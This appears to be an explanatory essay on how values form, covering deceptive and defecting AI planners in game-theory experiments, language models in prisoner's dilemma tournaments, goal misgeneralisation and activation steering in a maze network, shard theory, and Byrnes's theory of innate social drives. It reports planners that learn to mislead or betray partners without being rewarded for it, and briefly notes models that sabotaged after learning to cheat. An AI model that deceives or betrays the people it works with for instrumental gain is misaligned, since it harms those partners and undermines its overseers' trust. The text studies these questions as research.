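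In the repeated game, the same reasoning could lead to betrayal. Suppose a planner wants only points and has cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner for 20 rounds, with a 90% chance after each round that the game will continue. It then learns that the next round will be the last. Cooperating will earn it 3 points and defecting 5, and the partner will have no chance to retaliate. The planner defects, although its goal has not changed and it never wanted to harm its partner.

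In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) built planners that mislead in this way. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller, who watches the choice but doesn't know the buyer's tastes, then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer must buy one of them. The buyer's reward is the pleasure of each fruit minus the price and a penalty for walking, with nothing added for deceiving the seller.

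Suppose the apple is worth 6 to the buyer and the orange 4, and the walks cost 5.5 and 4.5. Suppose also that the seller charges 6 for whichever fruit the buyer chose first and 4 for the other. (The prices are invented; in the experiment the seller calculates them.)

- **Apple first.** The buyer gains 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. The second apple now costs 6 and the second orange 4, so either purchase brings 0. The total is 0.5.
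- **Orange first.** The buyer loses a little, 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. But the seller now takes it for an orange lover and charges only 4 for the apple, which brings 6 − 4 = 2. The total is 1.5.

A buyer takes the apple if it considers only the fruit in front of it, but takes the orange if it can predict the seller's reasoning. When Alon and colleagues gave the seller a model of the buyer that makes this prediction, the seller began to reinterpret the buyer's choices or ignore them. Earlier researchers had explicitly rewarded agents for hiding their intentions, and Alon and colleagues showed that this reward was unnecessary. However, they gave each planner a ready-made model of the other's mind, which a system outside the experiment would have to acquire for itself.

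The main objection to Omohundro's argument is that it assumes a system that looks far ahead and cares about little besides one goal. A trained system may not be like that. An action that would serve one of its goals may conflict with something else it values.

Suppose that in the last round of the game the planner also counts its partner's points, with a weight of *a*. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to it and defecting is worth 5 + 0 × *a*. With a weight of 0.5, the one Yoshida and Man gave to a partner's hunger, cooperating is worth 4.5, so the planner still defects. It cooperates if the weight is at least 2/3.

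Omohundro could accept all this, because he claimed only that the tendencies would appear unless something counteracted them. His argument gives good reason to think that a system can betray others without a specific drive to do so. How likely a given system is to betray anyone depends on what else it has come to value, which he could not determine in advance.

### Language models in the repeated game

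Researchers have entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) set models against 240 established strategies, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games had 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models tended to cooperate at first, retaliate against defection and then forgive it, as successful programs in such tournaments usually do.

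In another test, the opponent changed strategy partway through. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models kept cooperating for a while before they adjusted. In the paper's results, the models adapted in 3.7 rounds on average and ten human players in 5.4, but its introduction says the models were slower. The comparison is of little use because there were so few human players and the two accounts conflict.

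Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of another round, which allows a rough comparison with Axelrod's threshold. Most of their seven tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained places and low-scoring ones lost them. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models the payoffs and the chance that the game would end, and asked them to maximise their total score. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

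| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved roughly in line with the threshold, cooperating at the two settings above 2/3 and almost never at the one below. In the tournament below 2/3, it grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

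Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now outdated, and three settings are too few to show where Gemini's behaviour changed. The contrast between the models is still informative, because both were told to maximise their score and only Gemini started defecting when that scored better. GPT-4o mini may have misjudged the game, or its training may have left it with a habit of cooperating that the instruction did not override. We can't tell which from its moves alone.

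Most of Gemini's defections were not betrayals either, but refusals to trust a stranger. With a 25% chance of another round, the average game lasts about 1.3 rounds, so most opponents had no record of Gemini's cooperation to rely on. In a separate tournament with a 90% chance of another round, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played against one another, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time, and Claude was the most likely to resume cooperating after an opponent had exploited it.

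It is hard to say where the models got their strategies. When Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for a reason with each move, the models often discussed how long the game was likely to last and what kind of opponent they faced. The two researchers argue that the models were probably not just recalling the literature, because the opponents were unfamiliar and the endings uncertain. That may be true of the individual moves, but the models could have learned the general strategy in pretraining. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games in the world, and a standard textbook lesson is that a short game favours defection. Mitri's robots, by contrast, started from random genes and had nobody else's strategy to copy. The tournaments also don't show how further training affects a model's loyalty, which is a pressing question because some models went on to sabotage after learning to cheat.

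## Shard theory: human values from crude rewards

Even if people are born ready to feel gratitude, as Trivers proposed, a child still has to learn what a friend is and who its friends are. It is hard to see how genes could attach a feeling to an idea the child won't have for years.

In 2022 Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed shard theory. They argued that the genome supplies crude rewards, such as pleasure in sugar, and that learning builds a person's values on top of them, so genes don't specify those values directly. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP introduced the theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

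### What the genome can't reach

Genes can build a circuit that triggers reward when we taste sugar, because the signal always travels from receptors on the tongue to a predictable part of the brainstem. A concept like "my friend" is learned from experience, and the cells that encode it vary from brain to brain, so a circuit built before birth has no fixed location to connect to.

Turner compared this with finding the concept of a tree inside a trained artificial network. Researchers struggle to do that even when they can inspect the whole network, and the same problem would have to be solved genetically, in advance, for every newborn. His example was the fear of death. Genes can make a baby flinch at a loud noise, but they can't easily make the thought of death trigger fear, because nothing predetermines which cells will represent death.

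The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- **It learns most of its circuits from scratch.** Connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start out more or less random at the local scale. Genes still determine the overall layout and provide some reflexes.
- **It learns by predicting its own input.** A baby might guess what is at the edge of its view, then look and correct the guess. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and pretraining a language model is another example.
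- **It learns from reward.** When a reward arrives, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and actions that seem to have led to it.

The child learns a model of the world through prediction, and reward makes the child care about parts of that model. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the theory, adds that rewards are too rare to teach a brain much about a complicated world, so a capable learner needs prediction as well as reward.

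### From juice to friendship

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that likes juice. Its liking develops in three steps:

1. **Reflex.** The baby waves its arms about and happens to get a pouch of juice into its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever was active just beforehand, including a link from seeing a pouch to grabbing it.
2. **Search.** Later, the baby knows the room well enough to register that there is juice behind it. It happens to turn round, sees the pouch and grabs it. Now turning round gets some of the credit, so the baby becomes more likely to turn when it believes that juice is behind it.
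3. **Planning.** The child can now imagine the results of several actions before choosing one. The circuits that used to respond to a pouch in view also respond to a pouch in an imagined future, and they favour plans that end in juice, such as going to the kitchen and asking.

By the third step, the child can reach juice by routes it has never tried, so juice is a represented goal. The child doesn't need to know about its reward circuit or try to activate it. Juice became its goal because its brain was representing juice when the reward came.

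Even very crude credit assignment can produce this result. Udell suggests that the brain might strengthen whatever changed in the last 30 seconds. A baby that kicked just before drinking would then become slightly more likely to kick. But kicking doesn't reliably lead to juice, so over many drinks that habit would grow little, while the habit of looking for pouches would grow a lot. Responses to other things that usually precede juice would also grow stronger, perhaps including responses to the parent who hands it over. Udell therefore expects a simple learner to pick up many proxies for a reward instead of just one.

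A friendship can grow in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a person whose reward circuits activate when a friend smiles. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person tends to seek the friend's company and choose plans that please the friend. On this account, the genome had to make smiles rewarding but didn't have to specify what a friend is.

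### How shards compete

Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard, meaning a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. The sight of a pouch may activate a juice shard, and a friend's voice may activate a friendship shard. When several shards are active at once, each makes some plans more likely, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding.

Suppose a child in the kitchen can either stay and drink juice or go out to play with a friend. With the juice in view, the juice shard bids 3 for staying and the friendship shard bids 2 for going out, so the child stays. Then the friend knocks at the door. The child likes juice as much as before, so the juice bid stays at 3, but the friendship bid rises to 4 and the child goes out. These numbers are invented, because the theory has no formula for the strength of a bid.

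Something similar seems to happen in the lamprey, a primitive fish. *The Hungry Brain*, by Stephan Guyenet, describes how separate regions of the lamprey's brain each send a signal for one action, such as mating or fleeing. The striatum, deeper in the brain, holds all the actions back and releases only the one with the strongest signal. This supports the idea of competition, but it doesn't show that human loyalties work the same way.

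In an adult, shards can also influence which shards will be strong later. Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, yet they avoid it. A learner whose goal was reward itself should want to take it. According to Udell, people foresee that the drug would strengthen a desire for more of it at the expense of everything else they care about, so their other values lead them to avoid the first dose. His account also covers a drinker who does well until the sight of a bar activates the desire to drink. People have explained both cases without shards, as conflicts between desires, but shard theory also proposes where those desires come from.

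### A mouse in search of cheese

The theory should apply to any learner trained by reward, so researchers can test parts of it on machines. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded networks for steering a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In one experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse ran skilfully to the corner and ignored the cheese. As with the red doors, training had never separated the object from its usual position.

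Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. More varied training reduced the problem. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the mouse became better at finding cheese anywhere, though the corner still attracted it until the region was quite large. In another game, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level and the agent learned to run right. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then collect them wherever they lay.

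The coin-game agent had two parts, one that chose moves and one that predicted reward, and they learned different proxies. So even if we know what a system predicts will be rewarded, we can't predict exactly what it will do.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze networks under Turner's supervision. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. The team tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. In others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

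Three distances helped to predict the choice: how far the cheese was from the corner, how many steps it was from the fork, and how far it was from the fork in a straight line. Predictions based on these distances were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse's pursuit of cheese therefore depended on the circumstances, as one would expect from the theory.

The straight-line distance to the cheese matters most to the theory. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away but thirty steps by the path. If the mouse is trying only to get its reward quickly, only the number of steps should affect its behavior. If seeing nearby cheese activates a cheese shard, the straight-line distance should affect it too. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began. The team's first write-up, a post also called *Understanding and controlling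 a maze-solving policy network*, reported finding it even after allowing for the number of steps.

This is only modest support. In a later statistical check, the team rated the evidence for the straight-line effect as weak, although they list it among the robust effects in their paper. The network also analyses images in small patches, which might make nearby cheese more influential whether or not shard theory is right. In their first write-up, the team admitted that "cheese plus corner" was too simple a description of what the mouse pursued. They had expected those two goals and had dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

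### Editing the network's activity

Mini and colleagues also looked for activity inside the network that tracked the cheese's position. They examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of them, high numbers appeared at the cheese's position and moved when the cheese moved. The team then changed the network's activity while it ran, without retraining it.

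Some of these changes used what the team called a cheese vector. They recorded the activity with the cheese in a maze and again with it removed, then subtracted the second recording from the first. If two of the numbers were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the matching entries in the vector would be (1, 1). The full vector had 32,768 numbers. The team made a corner vector similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right point was higher up.

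| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the eleven channels from a maze with cheese in another place | The preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes |
| Copy them from a maze with cheese in the same place | The preferred move changed in 11% |
| Set one number in one channel to 5.5 | The mouse often went to the matching spot |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese |
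| Add the cheese vector | No clear change |
| Add the corner vector | The mouse became more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | The mouse became no less likely to go there |

Changing one of 32,768 numbers was enough to redirect the mouse, but only to some places. It worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

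The edits seem to have changed only where the mouse registered cheese, not what it was after. If someone tells Romeo that Juliet is in the orchard, he will change direction without loving her any less, and setting a number in a cheese-tracking channel looks like the same kind of intervention. The team's own results also point this way. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese, and the vector worked in a different maze if the cheese was in about the same place. The experiments show that the network represented the position of something it pursued and used that representation to steer. They don't isolate a separate "wanting" that could be turned up or down.

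This was one small network, and the team left open what its first results meant. They conjectured that similar subtraction might alter important traits, such as niceness or a tendency to deceive, in much larger models. In August 2023 Turner and others, including several of the maze team, reported steering language models by adding vectors to their activity. Other researchers had done the same the year before. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* now describes adding such a vector as the typical way to steer a network's representations, and says that it works when the concept lies along a straight line in the network's activity, which may not be true of every concept. The method's success is little evidence for or against shard theory, because researchers can steer a network this way whatever they believe about how its goals formed.

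### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory had revived the "blank slate", the view that people's minds come almost entirely from learning. Every serious version of that view allows newborns some drives, and even the strictest behaviourists accepted that sugar is rewarding from birth. Miller thought Pope and Turner had likewise kept a few crude rewards and attributed the rest to learning.

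Much of Miller's evidence came from behaviour genetics. Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with differences in their genes. A 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits put the average at 49%, and growing up in the same home usually made little difference. Miller cited heritability of about 40% for political values, and listed studies that found some genetic influence on religious, moral and economic values. Heritability also often rises with age. For intelligence, it is about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Miller argued that heritability should fall with age if genes set up only a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

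Pope replied that he would have guessed genes explain about half of the variation in values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. Reward circuits can differ from person to person, and they keep acting throughout life.

The error-driven rule shows why genetic influence could grow with age. Suppose that, because of their genes, one baby gets a reward of 1 from juice and another gets 0.5, and both have a learning rate of 0.5.

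| Drinks so far | First baby's value for juice | Second baby's value for juice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The babies start out alike, and the genetic difference shows only as they learn. Pope made the same point about artificial agents, which act at random before training and come to reflect their reward function as they train.

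So heritability doesn't refute the theory, because it measures how much genes contribute to differences between people without showing how they do so. Party loyalties can be heritable, perhaps because genes affect how rewarding people find novelty or how strongly they react to threats, but nobody supposes that the brain contains an inborn circuit for a particular political party. Turner gave mathematical skill as another example of a trait that is heritable but probably not built in.

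Miller's argument about specialisation is harder to answer. Evolutionary psychologists ask what problem a behaviour solved for our ancestors, and they have proposed specialised mechanisms for recognising kin, detecting cheats and feeling jealous. Miller thought that if genes couldn't build such mechanisms because they can't inspect a finished brain, they couldn't build a spine or a heart either. Genes don't need to inspect what they build, because variants that happen to build a better heart spread anyway.

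Pope answered that the difficulty arises only where an inborn circuit has to connect with something learned. A child's experience doesn't change where the heart forms, but it might change where the concept of a friend forms in the brain. This answer works for hearts but is less convincing for kin or mates, because a simple cue can stand in for the concept. A gosling can imprint on its mother without its genes having to locate the idea of "mother" in its brain. Evolution may have found many such shortcuts, as Byrnes's rival account of specific social drives supposes.

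Desires that first appear at puberty also seem hard to explain with a theory of learning from a few rewards, but Turner saw no reason why reward circuits couldn't switch on later in life. He conceded that a great deal depends on the first assumption. If it were false, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would have less confidence in the theory's account of how values form.

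### Does the theory predict enough?

Turner's and Pope's replies make shard theory more plausible but also harder to test. If reward circuits can vary between people, change with age and respond to all sorts of cues, the theory can accommodate almost any value a person might have. A reader who asked for falsifiable predictions was told that the best way to attack the theory was to attack its assumptions. It would fail, for instance, if the brain didn't learn from reward. Direct experiments on people would be difficult, because a person's shards should depend sensitively on a history of rewards that nobody has recorded.

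This is a weak defence, since many other theories of motivation also assume that the brain learns from reward. Some readers complained that the true parts of shard theory were not new, and that its new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with work in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. It also says that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make a person's learned values less tied to particular contexts.

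Another problem Udell lists is that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no new punishment. If an inborn circuit with no access to learned concepts assigns the credit, growing wiser shouldn't improve how it does so. Udell suggests that people may learn to control which thoughts they rehearse, but he calls this underexplained. He also wrote that the theory would probably not succeed, though he thought its competitors had little support either.

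Shard theory needs more predictions like the one about straight-line distance in the maze. A stronger test would be to use a network's rewards and training mazes to predict what it will come to pursue, then train it and check.

### Can a short reward produce complex values?

Pope also had a more general reason to think that people learn most of what they value. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each takes 2 bits to record, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. An adult brain contains far more detail than that, so Pope concluded that most of that detail must come from learning.

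One reader objected that a short program can produce a very long output, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. The genome's length limits how much independent information genes can contribute, but not how large or intricate a structure they can build. 750 megabytes is also plenty of room for hundreds of specific drives. We therefore can't infer how many drives people have from the size of the genome.

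A similar limit applies to values. Let the length of something be the number of bits in its shortest complete description. For a learner with a fixed starting state and no randomness in its learning,

length of the values ≤ length of the learner + length of the reward + length of the experience + a small constant

because anyone who had the learner, the reward and the experience could run the learning again and get the same values. The reward may be as short as "sugar is good", but the experience includes years of sights, sounds and conversations. A short reward specification therefore doesn't force the resulting values to be simple.

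Suppose a child grows up among 20 people and comes to like each of them a different amount. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1 possible rankings, about 2.4 billion billion, so specifying the child's ranking takes about 61 bits. The genome contains none of those bits, but the child could get them all from a reward for smiles and company, combined with experience of who provided them.

But a ranking can be this complex without reflecting love, since a random ranking of the 20 people would also take about 61 bits to describe. Miller's side of the argument is stronger on why people everywhere develop some of the same values, such as care for their children. The cause must be something common to nearly all human lives, which could be genes or regular features of the surroundings. For example, somebody looks after almost every child who survives. Miller agreed that genes rely on such regularities, but he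 objected to calling the result "learning" if that stopped people from asking what the genes contributed.

Turner and Miller are closer here than the phrase "blank slate" suggests. Turner accepted a reader's summary in which values come from a general learning algorithm and some evolved nudges, such as towards friendship and away from disgusting things. On that view, human values differ from chimpanzees' values mostly because humans learn more and live in different surroundings, while the nudges have hardly changed. Miller would expect many more nudges, each shaped for a particular problem.

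Experience can matter a lot even when the reward stays the same. Langosco's team trained 15 maze networks that differed only in where the cheese could appear, and the networks came to pursue the cheese to different degrees. But experience has limits, since months of meals didn't make up for the lack of something soft to hold for Harlow's wire-fed monkeys.

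## Steven Byrnes's account of innate social drives

Turner and Miller disagreed about how many innate drives human values require. Steve Byrnes agrees with Turner that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, but thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint first published in 2024 and revised in May 2026, he tries to work out how genes could attach a reaction to an idea such as "my friend is hurt" when nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will represent that idea.

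### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Genes determine its layout and learning rules but very little of its content, so at first it produces little more than random twitches. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds reactions that genes specify one by one. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares these reactions to the rules in tax software. When an animal is short of food, for instance, one group of cells in the hypothalamus makes it hungry, rewards it for finding food, slows its growth, lowers its fertility and dulls its pain.

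The steering part also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning part. The cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and people, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward winning respect.

Each part needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape growing overhead is often a diving bird, and a circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex couldn't do this, because it has to learn its categories first.

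Byrnes rejects the discredited theory that a rational new brain sits on top of a reptilian old one, although his account sounds similar. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, and that every motive ultimately comes from the steering part. In his account, compassion and curiosity depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem as much as hunger does.

### From detecting a person to reading a feeling

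Byrnes introduces the mechanism using spiders as an example. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to skittering movement and triggers a jolt of arousal. A small circuit in the part of the brain that learns, which he calls a short-term predictor, learns to predict the jolt from whatever the person is thinking about. The predictor's output can set off the reaction by itself, so eventually the person can react just from hearing that there is a spider behind them.

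He thinks people also have inborn detectors for human faces, voices and touch. These trigger what *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls the social attention reflex, a brief, involuntary shift of attention. A predictor learns to trigger this reflex, so thinking of an absent friend can also trigger it.

The reflex indicates that one is thinking about a person, but not how that person feels. Byrnes proposes that another predictor, which learns from the body's signals, supplies this information. When a child stubs its toe, the steering part receives a pain signal directly while the child's learned idea of pain is active in the cortex, and the predictor learns to associate the two. The child also learns, as part of its general knowledge of the world, that falls and grimaces go with pain.

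Suppose the child now sees a friend fall. The reflex draws the child's attention to the friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from its own body. During that moment, the sight of the friend, rather than the child's own sensations, determines whether the idea of pain is active, through the learned link between falls and pain. The predictor responds to the idea of pain as usual and sends its signal to the steering part, where a gate that opens only during the reflex lets the signal be treated as information about someone else.

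Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he admits that even this name is an overstatement. The child only needs to associate its friend with a feeling and doesn't have to imagine being the friend.

The predictor must also stop learning while the child attends to its friend. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.4 when the friend falls, although the child is unhurt and the true value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error-driven rule would cut the prediction to 0.2 after one fall and 0.1 after the next, and the prediction would keep shrinking until the child no longer reacted to other people's pain. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate drops to zero whenever the child's attention leaves its own body. The prediction then stays at 0.4, and only the child's own injuries can change it.

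In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that imprinting works in a similar way. A gosling's predictor for "mother" would learn only between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and would receive an error signal of zero for the rest of the bird's life.

### A friend hurt, then a rival hurt

To turn the reading of a feeling into a motive, Byrnes adds a setting that runs from enemy to friend and a measure of how much the encounter matters. He draws this as a circuit and gives no formula, but a simple version would be:

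reward = importance × friend-or-enemy setting × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben fall off his bicycle. (The numbers are invented.)

1. Ben's face and his cry set off Anna's inborn detectors, which trigger the social attention reflex.
2. Her attention moves to Ben, her idea of pain becomes active, and the predictor signals displeasure, say −0.8.
3. The gate is open, so the steering part treats the displeasure as Ben's.
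4. Ben's setting is +1 and the importance is 0.5, so Anna's reward is 0.5 × 1 × (−0.8) = −0.4. She finds his fall unpleasant and wants to help.

Then her rival Carl falls in the same way. The first three steps are identical, but Carl's setting is −1, so the reward is 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.8) = +0.4, and Anna enjoys his fall. The same circuit therefore produces either compassion or spite, depending on the sign of the setting.

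Importance explains why Anna might react more to some friends than to others. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but his boss's moods affect him more. If Ben were Anna's boss, with an importance of 1, his fall would lower her reward by 0.8.

Byrnes's theory depends heavily on the friend-or-enemy setting, which he mostly attributes to other circuits that he has yet to describe. He suggests that the setting for a person moves towards "friend" when that person's company coincides with good things, such as food for a hungry child. The same idea might explain resentment after a betrayal. The betrayer's company is now associated with loss, so the setting falls below zero and the betrayer's misfortunes become enjoyable. But until someone explains how the brain computes the setting, the theory can fit almost any pattern of love and hatred.

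This kind of compassion can also fail. Ben's pain punishes Anna, and she can end the punishment by looking away instead of helping. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists other ways to escape it, such as deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, an enemy or really doing fine. He thinks it is harder to explain why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people like to be seen as compassionate.

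### The wish to be liked

Byrnes thinks the existing circuit can also produce a wish to be liked, even though it doesn't distinguish between Ben being pleased with Anna and Ben just being pleased. The circuit responds most strongly when somebody looks at Anna or speaks to her. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about her, so the pleasure she detects is mostly pleasure with her. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and she comes to want Ben to think well of her.

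Byrnes sorts the rewards from the circuit into four kinds, according to whom the other person is thinking about:

| | Thinking about me | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval: I want my friends to like and admire me | Sympathy: I want my friends to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation: I want to pick fights with my enemies | Schadenfreude: I want my enemies to suffer |

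Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, but that people with a lot of one don't necessarily have a lot of the other, because different things set the circuit off in different people. Someone who barely notices a voice across the street but reacts strongly to being addressed would come to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Someone who reacts to distant voices but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming would come to care more about other people's welfare than about admiration. Byrnes thinks this second pattern describes many autistic people. He also predicts that calm thrill-seekers care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

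The theory also needs to explain whose approval people want. Byrnes used to say people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks the desire depends on how much is at stake in dealing with the other person. For example, his nine-year-old works tirelessly to impress his parents, but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolised him.

### How much of this is established?

Byrnes says his confidence falls with each step. He calls the early steps "rock-solid" and the specific social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. The evidence also weakens in roughly that order.

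| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Inborn detectors for one's own species | Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind, as in mating, fighting and parenting |
| Predictors that learn to anticipate innate reactions | Consistent with work on learning; fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre |
| A reflex that turns attention away from one's own body | Nobody has located it; Byrnes guesses that it is in the hypothalamus |
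| Reading another person's feeling through a gate | Introspection, and the lack of an alternative that Byrnes finds workable |
| One circuit for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked | Everyday observation |

The fruit-fly evidence comes from the essay in Asterisk, which calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes is also still revising the middle steps. In May 2026, he rewrote his account of attention and of reading feelings, partly to correct errors.

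Experiments on rats offer some support for selective compassion. In one that Byrnes cites, rats released a trapped companion only when they were on friendly terms with it. A friend-or-enemy setting would produce this behavior, but Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could too, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. He has found no evidence either way on whether rats will make an effort to cause a rival to suffer, as opposed to threatening or attacking it by instinct.

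One reader doubted that "she's happy" and "I'm happy" have enough in common for a predictor trained on one to respond to the other. Byrnes compared them with "she's juggling" and "I'm juggling", which plainly share the idea of juggling. The comparison makes it likely that people use one concept of happiness for themselves and others, but it doesn't show that this concept reaches a predictor of the kind he describes.

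In his account, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The steering part can process signals for pain or arousal, but it has no circuit for saxophones, so no social instinct can respond directly to the fact that Ben is looking at one. An innate reaction to what another person sees or believes, with no feeling involved, would therefore count against the theory. Researchers could test it more directly by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each group of cells that receives them to look for the reflex.

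### Many kinds of cell below the cortex

The best-known evidence for the two-part division comes from counting kinds of brain cell. Biologists can now classify millions of cells by which genes are active in them, and several groups have done this for the whole mouse brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results. Cell types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more cells, but these mostly repeat the same types with modest local differences. One earlier researcher, judging from the retina, had thought the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

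Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

number of cell types = constant × (number of neurons)ᵏ

The exponent *k* sets how fast variety grows with size. If *k* were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as many types. If *k* were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many. Both exponents are made up for illustration. Chen and Macosko put *k* below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions.

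They explain the difference much as Byrnes would. A general learner can improve by adding copies of the same unit, but each innate reaction needs its own machinery. Even swallowing requires the brainstem to operate dozens of muscles in sequence and keep food out of the airway.

The example of swallowing also shows why the cell counts are limited evidence about values. An animal needs specialised cells to breathe, keep warm and digest food, so a wide variety of cells in the brainstem doesn't necessarily mean a wide variety of social drives. Uniform cells don't show that the cortex starts out nearly empty either, because genes could wire the same types of cell together in different ways. The counts fit Byrnes's theory but aren't an independent test of it, because Chen and Macosko use his two-part division to interpret them. The atlases are also of mice, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

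Stimulating the cells is more informative. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering regions produced thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases tie some emotions to the steering regions, though the stimulated cells may be only one part of the process that produces them.

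### Dozens of drives or a handful?

Besides the circuit for compassion and spite, Byrnes mentions probable separate circuits in *Social drives 1* for play, loneliness, love, lust, the wish to be feared and the wish for company. He doesn't add a drive for every emotion, and says in a comment under *Social drives 1* that he no longer thinks envy is a social instinct.

Shard theory assumes far less than Byrnes does, only some crude rewards and a few nudges. Some of his critics go further and argue that a general drive to learn and to gain control of one's surroundings explains most of what people do, including the pursuit of status, and that children want approval because it is useful.

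Byrnes replies that children want admiration very early, even when it brings them nothing. He adds that he would be more thrilled to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. The desire for admiration also seems to exist in every culture and to be nearly absent in some psychopaths, as one might expect of a drive that varies in strength. These points are reasonable, but a learned desire for admiration could look the same. A child whose parents have often followed praise with hugs and treats might come to want praise for its own sake, just as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent kept reaching the green square after its caregiver had gone.

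A better test would be to switch off small groups of hypothalamic cells in adult animals. If Byrnes is right, an animal should sometimes lose one social motive while remaining as hungry, curious and quick to learn as before. If social motives are by-products of a few general drives, they should weaken only when those drives or learning weaken. Using adults would avoid the kind of compensation that may have occurred in the voles without oxytocin receptors.

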